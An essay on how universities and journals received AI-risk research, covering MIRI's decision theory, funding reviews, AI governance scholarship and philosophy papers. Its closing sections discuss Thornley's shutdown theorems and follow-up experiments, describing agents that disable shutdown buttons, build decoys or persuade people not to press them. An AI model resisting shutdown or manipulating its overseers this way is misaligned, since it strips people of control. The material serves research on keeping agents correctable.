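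Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong. In his version of the blackmail case, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1, and he finds it absurd to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse seldom receive such demands. (With the figures above, refusing to pay $1 would be the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly approached fewer than about one refuser in a million.) But he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. His disagreement was not his reason for opposing publication, and he says he rarely finds the arguments in published papers convincing.

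His reasons concern how well the authors argued their case. He thought the paper made a significant point but was not clear enough, was not properly placed in the literature, and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments. It sometimes defined functional decision theory by what would happen if the agent performed an act, and sometimes by what would happen if the theory recommended that act. It did not mention two earlier proposals that closely resemble the theory, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. He also thought many of its criticisms of the rival theories were unoriginal or mistaken.

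His most serious technical complaint is about a gap the authors had acknowledged. Under the theory, an agent has to suppose that its decision procedure gives some output. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function whose output is in fact "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could conclude that taking both boxes would make it rich, or that doing so would make it poor. The authors gave no method for working out what would follow from such a supposition. Soares accepts that this kind of reasoning needs a theory of logical uncertainty, so the decision theory depended on another unfinished part of the programme.

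Readers on the online forum LessWrong defended the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. Some argued that Schwarz's blackmail case could never arise, since a perfect predictor would not blackmail someone who would refuse. Others replied that the paper applied the theory to imperfect predictors. One commenter thought mainstream philosophers could hardly recognise that they assume how you got into a situation doesn't affect what you should do in it. Another answered that it was too early to blame philosophers' rigidity, because the paper had not stated or defended the views its argument seemed to need.

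The dispute is partly about what decision theory is for. Schwarz accepts that one can ask which decision rule an engineer should give an agent so that it does best over its lifetime, and that purely selfish agents might do better with functional decision theory. But he thinks it is a separate question what an agent should rationally do once a blackmailer has made a demand. He would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and also cares about others, or is vengeful enough to deter blackmailers. MIRI cared most about the engineer's question, which is close to what Thornley later called constructive decision theory. But the paper presented its answer as a theory of rationality, and so invited the objections that philosophers make to such theories.

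At least one journal did accept a paper on the theory. In the year that readers were debating Schwarz's post, MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. MIRI noted that a poll had ranked the journal second in the field for quality. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) sets out functional decision theory in thirty pages and gives new counterexamples to both of its rivals.

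The title comes from an old story. A man learns in Damascus that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death, having predicted this, is waiting. Under causal decision theory, the man's choice is unstable. If he decides to flee, Death is probably in Aleppo, so he should stay, but once he decides to stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so he should flee. Under functional decision theory, he recognizes that Death's prediction will match his decision either way, so he may as well stay in Damascus and avoid the journey.

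Philosophy had some room for this work. A leading journal published the theory, and Schwarz thought the rejected paper could probably have been published after more revision. By his account, highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so they reject most papers by professional philosophers too. The accepted paper had a professional philosopher as a co-author. He may have known better what referees expect, or made them more willing to trust the work, but with only two papers we can't tell which.

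Functional decision theory remained disputed among philosophers after publication. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a largely negative assessment, to help explain the gap between academic decision theorists and the community around MIRI.

### "Logical Induction" and the 2016 reviews

MIRI's most substantial result on logical uncertainty, "Logical Induction", describes an algorithm that gives mathematical statements sensible probabilities before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm works like a market in which a statement's probability is the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

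For example, suppose the market priced each of the ten possible values of some digit of π at 20 cents. A trader could sell one bet on each value for $2 in total and pay out only $1. Prices that let traders do this forever would break the rule, so the probabilities implied by the ten prices come to add up to 1. Suppose the market also priced "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for one digit after another. A trader who kept selling would profit, because only about a tenth of the digits are sevens. The market's prices therefore come to reflect both logical relations and statistical patterns. MIRI had previously handled these in separate papers, and Soares says the simple methods for the two had seemed incompatible.

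"Logical Induction" came out in an unusual way for a result its authors valued so highly. MIRI lists it as a preprint from September 2016, with an abridged version in its own technical report series. A short version appeared at the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a small meeting for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. The full paper runs to more than a hundred pages, far longer than most journals in these fields would print.

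Open Philanthropy was reviewing MIRI's research at about this time, in a process that resembled a tenure review in some ways. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. Open Philanthropy sent the four that existed in writing to seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and to its own technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The fifth, logical induction, got no outside review because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

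The funder had difficulty finding reviewers because, it observed, MIRI's work often did not fall within any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge it. It found only one outside reviewer for a paper on software that can check proofs about programs much like itself. That reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately, praised the writing, and called the results an important milestone. The paper had already appeared at a conference on theorem proving, a small but established part of computer science.

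Reviewers were less impressed by a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One asked why the properties MIRI chose were the right ones, and pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, which makes it useless in practice. The reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were clever but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that the existing ideal theories of prediction can't run on any computer, so an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time is progress. Both were right about the running time, but the reviewer wanted help for a decision maker with limited time, while Soares wanted to know whether the problem had any solution.

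Some of the criticism did not depend on what one thought the research was for. A reviewer of a paper on learning from delayed feedback found several problems in the proof of its main theorem. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. Soares also conceded that the notation was more unusual than it needed to be, because MIRI's researchers "aren't natives to this subfield".

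Overall, reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the theorem-proving paper and another that divided them. Open Philanthropy summarized the total output as about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. MIRI (2016) still called the grant its largest so far.

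Open Philanthropy (2017) soon took a more favourable view and awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. It remained sceptical of most of its advisers' arguments, but now saw a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had made other grants in the area. A university department that collects ten letters probably could not change its mind after one strong letter, as the foundation did.

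### Poor fit or weak work

Soares thought the poor fit with academia was a reason for MIRI to exist. He wrote that such problems were often "an awkward fit for academia", and that MIRI expected to achieve more on questions that suited no established method. MIRI deliberately avoided problems that machine learning researchers were likely to solve anyway, so its poor fit with university departments was partly its own choice.

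Yudkowsky's comments before the reviews show how far MIRI's standards differed from academic ones. He thought useful safety techniques would probably have a very simple core, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who had never struggled with the problem. In his view, a difficult proof often meant that MIRI was still confused. Departments and journals value difficulty highly, and Open Philanthropy asked its outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made progress. That prediction may well be right, but it makes the research very hard to evaluate, because a bad review is then only weak evidence that MIRI had made no progress.

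Critics had a simpler explanation, that the work was not rigorous or useful enough. The best evidence for this comes from Open Philanthropy's advisers. They worried about AI risk and had no discipline to defend, so stigma and departmental boundaries can't easily explain their doubts. Most of them did not believe that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI was built within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. This looks like good judgement in hindsight, although some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable.

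However, doubts about usefulness explain funding decisions better than they explain academic appointments. Philosophy departments employ people who study Newcomb's problem for its own sake, without requiring that a decision theorist's work make AI safer. They do require clear argument and knowledge of the literature, and Schwarz found both lacking. The computer science reviewers made similar complaints.

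These complaints also make the two explanations less distinct. Self-taught researchers typically use unfamiliar notation and miss references, and doctoral supervisors spend much of their time correcting these faults. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive than an unsupervised one. If no department was likely to train people for this research, poor fit may have caused some of the weaknesses critics noticed. The research could also have been weak for other reasons. MIRI could have recruited more co-authors like Levinstein, and Open Philanthropy criticised it for having little contact with mainstream academia.

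Stigma also played some part. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to be associated with it. But the outside reviewers mostly discussed definitions, proofs and motivation, and even the one who made the remark about sensibilities was enthusiastic about the general area.

### What became of the programme

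MIRI stopped this research because it grew more pessimistic, not because its main funder withdrew. Good Ventures, the foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, records a further $2,652,500 in funding for MIRI over two years. In 2020 MIRI reported that a newer set of research directions, mostly kept private, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left that year.

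Program games have the clearest place in a university. At Carnegie Mellon University, Vincent Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab in the computer science department, and Oesterheld joined him there as a doctoral student. In 2025 they and Emery Cooper presented a paper at AAAI, a major AI conference, on which outcomes programs can reach by simulating one another. Computer scientists have studied game theory for decades, so the department could recognise this work without creating a new field. The department also gained a supervisor who could train others.

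More of the work on embedded agents and the general theory of agency stayed outside universities. In the forum debate *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one participant argued that independent researchers such as Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, together with MIRI, were making more progress on some concrete problems than anyone in academia. Kosoy and Wentworth were still working outside universities in 2025. The same participant thought that people should decide case by case, because some safety projects clearly suited academia and others were a terrible fit.

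Both parts of the programme came from the same community and presumably carried much the same stigma, so the difference between them gives some support to the poor-fit explanation. But program games also have exact definitions and theorems that outsiders can check, while researchers on embedded agency are often still looking for the right definitions. Greater rigour could therefore also explain why program games succeeded.

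## AI governance across law, international relations and public policy

AI governance draws on more fields than agent foundations does, but most of those fields already have large departments or professional schools. A politics department can hire someone who studies an AI arms race for much the same reasons it would hire someone who studies a nuclear arms race. If departments hold this research back, the effect should appear less in hiring than in research on questions that need several kinds of training at once.

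### Dafoe's agenda

The political scientist Allan Dafoe mapped the field early and in detail. While an assistant professor at Yale, he gave a talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, at CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security. According to CISAC's abstract, work in the field "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise". Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) then set out the field's questions in a report of about fifty pages, published by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford.

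Dafoe compares the task to planning a new city. Somebody has to know the price and strength of steel, somebody has to understand the quarrels between developers and residents, and somebody has to decide what a good city would look like. He divides AI governance in the same way and names the expertise that each part needs:

- The technical landscape, meaning what AI systems could do and when, needs AI researchers, economic modellers, statisticians, forecasters, historians of technology, and some knowledge of neuroscience and evolution.
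- AI politics needs specialists in domestic politics, international relations and national security, who would use mathematical models, historical cases and statistics.
- Ideal governance, or what we would build if everyone cooperated, needs scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion, along with the political scientists and economists who study how institutions work.

Law is missing from these lists, although Dafoe discusses treaties, customary international law and constitutions. He advises the field to recruit political scientists and economists "rather than trying to reinvent good governance", and says their disciplines had so far neglected the subject.

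He gives two reasons why a question might be neglected. It may fall outside the focus of established research communities, which is close to the explanation that it fits no department. Working on it may also bring no profit or power to anyone in particular, because the harm would spread across countries and generations. This second reason would apply however universities were organised.

### One question in four fields

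Lawyers, international relations scholars, policy researchers and economists all study whether governments should license or audit the companies that build the most capable AI models, or whether courts should make those companies pay for the harm they cause. But they divide the question into different parts.

A lawyer would probably begin with what the law already requires. Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation. Under negligence, its most general rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence with some qualifications, partly because much of the benefit of an AI model goes to people other than its developer.

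For example, suppose a model still has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm after its developer has taken all reasonable care. The expected harm is $5 million. The developer expects to earn $3 million from the model, and everyone else would gain $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $2 million on average and so would not release the model, although society would be $18 million better off with it. Under negligence, the developer would release it, but if the harm occurred, the victims would bear the loss.

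Other lawyers and campaigners prefer different liability rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, on the grounds that the law has always treated such risks as abnormally dangerous. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would let the rule vary with the application and the type of harm.

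Any liability rule is weaker when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay only a tenth of it. Ramakrishnan also expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that officials or neutral outside experts urgently need the power to check how developers handle risk. Much of the question would then fall under administrative law, where lawyers ask whether a statute allows an agency to demand a licence or an audit, and how a company can challenge the agency's decision.

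Ramakrishnan relies largely on legal doctrine, court cases and arguments about incentives. The article, published in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is about ninety pages long, which is normal for a law review but too long for most journals in the other three fields.

In international relations, a government may hesitate to restrain its own AI developers if a rival government does not do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and use. It borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a country's declarations are correct and complete. If a country declares ten data centres, inspectors can visit them to check that the declaration is correct, but they also have to search for undeclared ones to check that it is complete.

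The evidence here comes from the record of past treaties and from what instruments and inspectors could detect. Some of that record is discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that none has taken place. The paper also finds that many ideal verification methods are not yet technically feasible, though physical inspection of data centres can often stand in for them. It adds that a national regulator could use the same approaches on companies, so the work also applies directly to domestic audits, even though it was written with treaties in mind.

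Policy researchers are more concerned with which institution should govern AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as America's default way of governing AI developers. Some form of it almost certainly applies to them already, and judges will settle the details case by case unless legislatures act first. The paper also notes that the most prominent US AI bills relied on tort law, particularly negligence, for enforcement.

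A policy researcher deciding between courts, agencies and private bodies would typically look at how similar institutions have performed, but for AI there is little track record so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on the long-term effects is limited. It also warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind competitors that put speed first.

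Economists have modeled that last worry mathematically. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment or public institutions, rises at a fixed rate between 0 and 1. While the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

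Suppose the safety threshold rises by 0.4 units a year. If both firms race, the gap between capability and safety grows by 0.6 units a year. If both pause when the gap is 1 unit, safety catches up in two and a half years, but if the gap is 5 units, it takes twelve and a half. Each further step above the threshold also adds no more danger than the step before. Both facts help explain one of the model's main results, that evenly matched firms may pause when slightly above the threshold but race once far above it.

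When the risk is intermediate, the model has one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both slow down. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so an agreement could help simply by changing expectations. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also favour slowing down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons why a firm might go too fast: it discounts the future, ignores the danger it creates for others, and wants the prize for arriving first. Liability could in principle correct the second, because a firm that pays for harm to others has a reason to take that harm into account, but it would not remove the prize.

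Economists accept a model as evidence if its conclusions follow from stated assumptions, and then argue about the assumptions. One model implied that weak safety regulation could backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its omission of competition between the firms that buy AI. Researchers also run experiments, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a simplified race and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. It is uncertain how far this applies to the board of an AI company, whose members have more at stake and more time to think.

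### Who cites whom

Ramakrishnan's article and the papers on verification, private governance and the race between two firms had little chance to cite one another because they all appeared within about a year and a half. The private governance paper came out in April 2025, the verification paper in July 2025, and the other two in 2026. The earlier work each one builds on is more informative than whether they cite one another.

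Law and policy are closely connected. The private governance paper cites a guide to American tort liability for AI damage that Ramakrishnan and two co-authors wrote for RAND, a research organisation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), on whether insurers could push developers towards safety, cites the same guide.

The race models draw on different earlier research. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another economic model in which competing firms face a shared danger, places itself in a literature on research races that dates to the early 1980s. The verification paper starts from studies of how states negotiated, designed and carried out arms control treaties, and adds recent work on controlling AI through computing power.

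One older model has crossed between fields. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote "Racing to the precipice" at FHI, which released it as a technical report in 2013, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. It models AI developers who trade safety for speed. Dafoe's agenda cites it, as do the two economics papers on prizes and on racing to ruin. So does *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China. The model is short and simple and has no strong home discipline. It seems to have spread easily, perhaps because people in other fields could understand it and economists could improve it.

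Citations can also understate how much people talk to each other. In his acknowledgements, Ramakrishnan thanks the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and the policy researcher Helen Toner, along with dozens of lawyers. His opening footnotes cite both technical surveys of language models and court filings, so reading computer science is evidently no great obstacle for a law professor.

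### Leaving Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tried to bring these fields together in one place. It grew out of a Yale research group founded in 2016 and the Governance of AI Program, which Dafoe came to FHI to set up in 2017. By GovAI's account, he founded the centre in 2018, when he was Oxford's Associate Professor in the International Politics of AI. Oxford Talks' *AI Governance* (2018) lists him presenting the agenda that October at the Oxford politics department's research colloquium on international relations.

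FHI, however, belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the governance group became FHI's largest team before leaving the university in 2021. There are two accounts of why the group left.

GovAI explained the decision soon afterwards in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford told the centre that he could not hold both posts, and the centre's affiliation with the university depended on his appointment there. GovAI had already been considering becoming a non-profit because the administrative costs would be much lower, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

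Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, writes instead that the team left to escape bureaucratic restrictions that the Philosophy Faculty's administrators had imposed. By then the faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising.

The two accounts are compatible, since a job offer can determine when people make a move they already wanted to make. Both have weaknesses as evidence. GovAI had good reason to be polite, because several of the people it hoped to keep still needed the university's approval to take part. Sandberg wrote after the faculty had closed his institute, and he warns that his history is not impartial.

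Neither account describes anyone at Oxford rejecting the research because it belonged to the wrong discipline. A ban on holding two jobs could also have applied to a chemist. But the university's structure still mattered, because GovAI's place at Oxford depended on one person's appointment, whereas a politics department keeps its affiliation when its head takes a job in industry.

Independence created a different problem for GovAI, because an employee of an AI company helped to lead it. Readers of the announcement asked how the centre could then study the regulation of such companies. GovAI replied that it would continue to work on regulation. It planned a board on which no single sector held a majority, and said that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions.

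According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and about $770,000 from two other funders by July 2022. Open Philanthropy was also FHI's most important funder, so the move changed who administered the money more than who supplied it.

GovAI has since published across several fields, listing papers in *International Organization*, a leading journal of international relations, and at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Its *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* addresses the liability question. Its researchers can therefore satisfy specialist referees while working outside any department. But as a non-profit, GovAI could offer junior people only short fellowships, and a student who wanted a doctorate still needed a university.

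### Posts and doctoral training

Law schools have absorbed AI governance easily. Ramakrishnan is an associate professor at Yale Law School, and his article clearly belongs to tort law. He notes that earlier legal scholarship on AI liability dealt mostly with self-driving cars and medical devices. Law professors could stay within their specialty while moving from a car that hits a pedestrian to a model that helps someone build a weapon. Something similar happened in demography, where researchers found posts in sociology or economics departments. Posts in AI governance are also hard to count as a result, because their holders appear on staff lists as tort lawyers or political scientists.

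Established scholars can also change topic. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel discussion, Robert Trager recalls that he was a political science professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, when Dafoe first tried to recruit him in 2016. He thought the subject was important but assumed others knew more about it. He changed his mind in 2019 after visiting Oxford, where people told him that since nobody had solved world peace, alignment needed a technical solution. The argument "made absolutely no sense" to him, and he decided the field needed people who understood politics. By this account, his own doubts delayed him, and he mentions no objection from his department.

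Trager now directs Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, part of the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg describes the school as a structure that crosses faculty boundaries, which suits the subject better than a home in philosophy. At the time of the panel, the initiative was investing heavily in technical AI governance and planned to train doctoral students in computer science and engineering.

FHI had used a similar method. In 2018 it began to fund doctoral students across Oxford whose work was close to its own, and they took degrees in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects. In both schemes a centre provides the money and the topic, while a department teaches the student and awards the degree. The graduate can then apply for ordinary jobs in that discipline, but the thesis has to satisfy examiners from a single field.

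Policy schools may offer more freedom. Gillian Hadfield, who has a law degree and a doctorate in economics, told the same panel that after 35 years she had taught her last law school class. She had moved to a new school of government and policy at Johns Hopkins University, with a joint appointment in computer science. Professors at a new school face fewer settled expectations about what they should publish. But Hadfield already had a long record when she arrived, and a young researcher with the same mixture of interests would still face the difficulties of joint appointments.

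### Harmless specialisation or a gap

There is a good case that the division of labour does little damage. Ramakrishnan spends about sixteen pages on how companies train, improve and release models before he turns to liability rules, so a lawyer can learn the technical background the argument requires. Dafoe thought that newcomers to AI governance might need several months to get up to speed, which is far less time than a doctorate takes. A single department for the whole subject might also judge each part less well, because few people could check both an economist's equilibrium and a lawyer's reading of negligence.

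The case is weaker where the fields all depend on the same unanswered question of what an outsider can learn by examining a model or a data centre. Ramakrishnan wants outside experts to make sure that developers investigate risks properly. In the model of two racing firms, slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Treaty inspectors need to know whether a country has kept its promises.

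In 2018, Dafoe asked how far outsiders would be able to observe whether an AI system was safe. The problem remains largely unsolved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently. AI has no equivalent, and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has not yet produced evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive. Even a paper on liability, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), lists better ways of evaluating human oversight among its top research priorities.

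Departments may not be to blame for this, because the missing knowledge is mainly technical and putting a lawyer, an economist and an engineer in one department would not supply it. The division between departments probably does more harm by influencing which technical problems researchers choose. Trager worried on the panel that researchers were neglecting technical approaches that would help with governance in favour of ones that make a given level of performance safer. A computer scientist gets obvious credit for a safer model. A measurement that would satisfy a suspicious inspector may be just as useful, but its value depends on treaties and courts, which the scientist's colleagues don't study.

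Other gaps need no new science. A tort lawyer and a game theorist, for example, could probably make progress with existing tools on how liability affects races between AI companies. If liability discourages companies from disclosing what they know, as Ramakrishnan expects, and if firms race harder when they can't see each other's progress, stricter liability could make a race worse. But it might ease the race, since a firm that must pay for harm has less to gain from speed. The information a company hides from a court may also differ from what its rivals want to know. Economists have started to compare liability with regulation, but usually in models where the firm already knows its risks, whereas Ramakrishnan worries that it may prefer not to find out.

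## What philosophy departments and journals accepted

To accept functional decision theory, philosophers would have to replace their existing theories of rational choice, and it met a good deal of resistance. Most philosophical work on AI risk requires less change to existing views. A typical paper checks whether one step in an argument that AI could be dangerous is valid, or works out what the argument's terms mean.

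The Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre where Thornley worked, closed in July 2025. The philosophy section of its full publication list has 13 items on risks from AI. Six had appeared in journals: three in *Philosophical Studies* and one each in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophy Compass* and *AI & Society*. Adam Bales wrote or co-wrote four of the six, and Thornley and David Thorstad wrote one each. The rest were four working papers, a conference paper, a submission to the United Nations and a paper with no stated venue.

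The table compares these items with two neighbouring parts of the list. "Digital minds" covers questions such as whether an AI system could be conscious. The journal column includes papers accepted but not yet printed.

| Part of the list | Items | In journals | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | 13 | 6 (46%) | 7 |
| Digital minds | 9 | 5 (56%) | 4 |
| Decision theory and related ethics | 27 | 19 (70%) | 8 |

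The decision theory papers also reached more prestigious journals. Five appeared in *Noûs* and one each in *Mind*, *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. None of the papers on AI risk appeared in these journals. Timing explains some of the difference, because all seven AI items that had no journal were from 2024 or 2025, and journals may have accepted some of them since.

### Questions that suit philosophers

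Bales's paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly* is about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems seize power from people. In his abstract for the Global Priorities Institute's *Working Papers Series*, he grants that the likelihood of a takeover depends on empirical questions that philosophers are often "poorly placed" to answer. He therefore starts with prior questions, such as what it means for AI systems to be empowered and people to be disempowered. A referee can judge his answer to that question without knowing how AI models are trained.

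AI risk research could also enter philosophy through decision theory, whose tools philosophers already had. The institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, suggested using decision-theoretic models to study how individual AI systems would behave, and cited work by Bales and Thornley as examples.

Journals have also published surveys that lecturers can assign. Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reviewed the arguments that AI poses a catastrophic risk. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, then reviewed the proposed remedies, including ways to supervise systems much more capable than their designers.

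### Thornley's theorems

The First Theorem in Thornley's paper links what an agent prefers to what it does. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button if it leaves the button alone. It can interfere to lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The agent will lower the chance if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and raise it if it prefers to be off. The theorem has six conditions, most of which are hard to give up. For example, the agent has to think at least one step ahead and want better odds of whatever it prefers. The easiest condition to doubt is that the agent does not mind the act of tampering itself.

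An agent with no preference about the button could still leave it alone. But the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent with complete preferences can rarely lack a preference about the button. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A slight improvement to one option is enough to break exact indifference. If you are exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar a year for one of them should make you prefer it.

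Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life, which ends when someone presses the button, or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 3 in a long life. Then it must prefer 4 facts in a long life to 3 in a short one, and 4 in a short life to 3 in a long one. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

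The Third Theorem, which also assumes complete preferences, shows that the time and resources interfering usually takes may not deter a patient agent. Suppose the agent can either discover 50 facts now and then shut down, or spend the time disabling the button and discover 101 facts at the next step. If it would normally wait for 101 facts rather than take 50 now, it will disable the button, provided it doesn't value the extra time in itself. More patient agents will give up more to interfere, but impatient agents are not very useful.

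To be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, designers must make it violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley examines each condition and finds none that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would clearly help. Training the agent to dislike tampering looks promising, but he doubts anyone could tell what it had learned. It might learn not to block the button but still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one.

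### Where the solution and the experiments went

Thornley mentions his own proposal in one sentence of the published paper, saying that he is exploring agents with incomplete preferences in other work. People often seem to have such preferences. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music may be no closer to a decision if the law firm offers another dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because an indifferent person would choose law for the extra dollar.

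An agent could have such a gap in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer within a life of a given length. It would do its job well and have no reason to interfere with the button. Thornley set out this idea in a 2024 working paper and again in a 2025 one, where he called it POST-agency, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". He and four co-authors presented experiments on such agents at the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2025.

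Carissa Cullen and colleagues continued the experiments in 2026. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how they trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where an agent could press a button to make the game last longer. They scored each agent on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in a game of length l ÷ most coins possible in that length)

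P(l) is the probability that the game has length l, and each sum runs over the possible lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that produces each length half the time gets the highest Neutrality score, 1. An agent that makes the game long 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects to how Usefulness is defined. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. A fully neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent always presses the button that prolongs the game and collects 100. Both get the maximum Usefulness score, because the measure compares an agent only with others whose games were equally long. He calls the 49.5-coin difference a safety tax, and reports that Cullen and colleagues know about it. The tax seems hard to avoid, since an agent that will prolong its life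 for 99 more coins is the kind of agent the theorems give reason to worry about.

Only the theorems had reached a philosophy journal when the institute drew up its list. At least a year later, *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), a paper on testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, still cited the theorems from *Philosophical Studies*, the experiments from the conference and POST-agency as a preprint. This doesn't show that a journal rejected the solution, because Thornley may not have submitted it to one. But a philosophy department that counted only journal articles would have credited him with one of this programme's four papers on the list.

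The split probably harmed readers less. Thornley also posted the theorems as a preprint in the computer science section of a public server. The technical paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person.

### Philosophers who reject the arguments

Thornley's paper starts two pages after the end of Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" in the printed volume of *Philosophical Studies*, according to the catalogue of the Digitale Bibliotheek. Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which many arguments for catastrophic risk have relied on. He had been at the Global Priorities Institute too, and was at Vanderbilt University by the time of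 a later working paper.

Thorstad has since criticised the First Theorem for describing an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk but drops it when asked. A request to shut down, he argues, is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so an agent that cares about the results should become more willing to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind defying a clear request, so it won't meet the theorem's condition of not caring about tampering. Predicting a catastrophe from the theorem requires assuming that agents will care very little about what people want, and Thorstad thinks this assumption needs its own defence.

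Thornley gives a partial answer in his paper. He wants a design that would keep a powerful agent under control even if its other goals were wrong, and nobody can yet check how strongly a trained system cares about people's wishes. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that ignores an urgent warning of catastrophe. Both can be largely right, because Thornley asks what would guarantee safety and Thorstad asks how likely disaster is.

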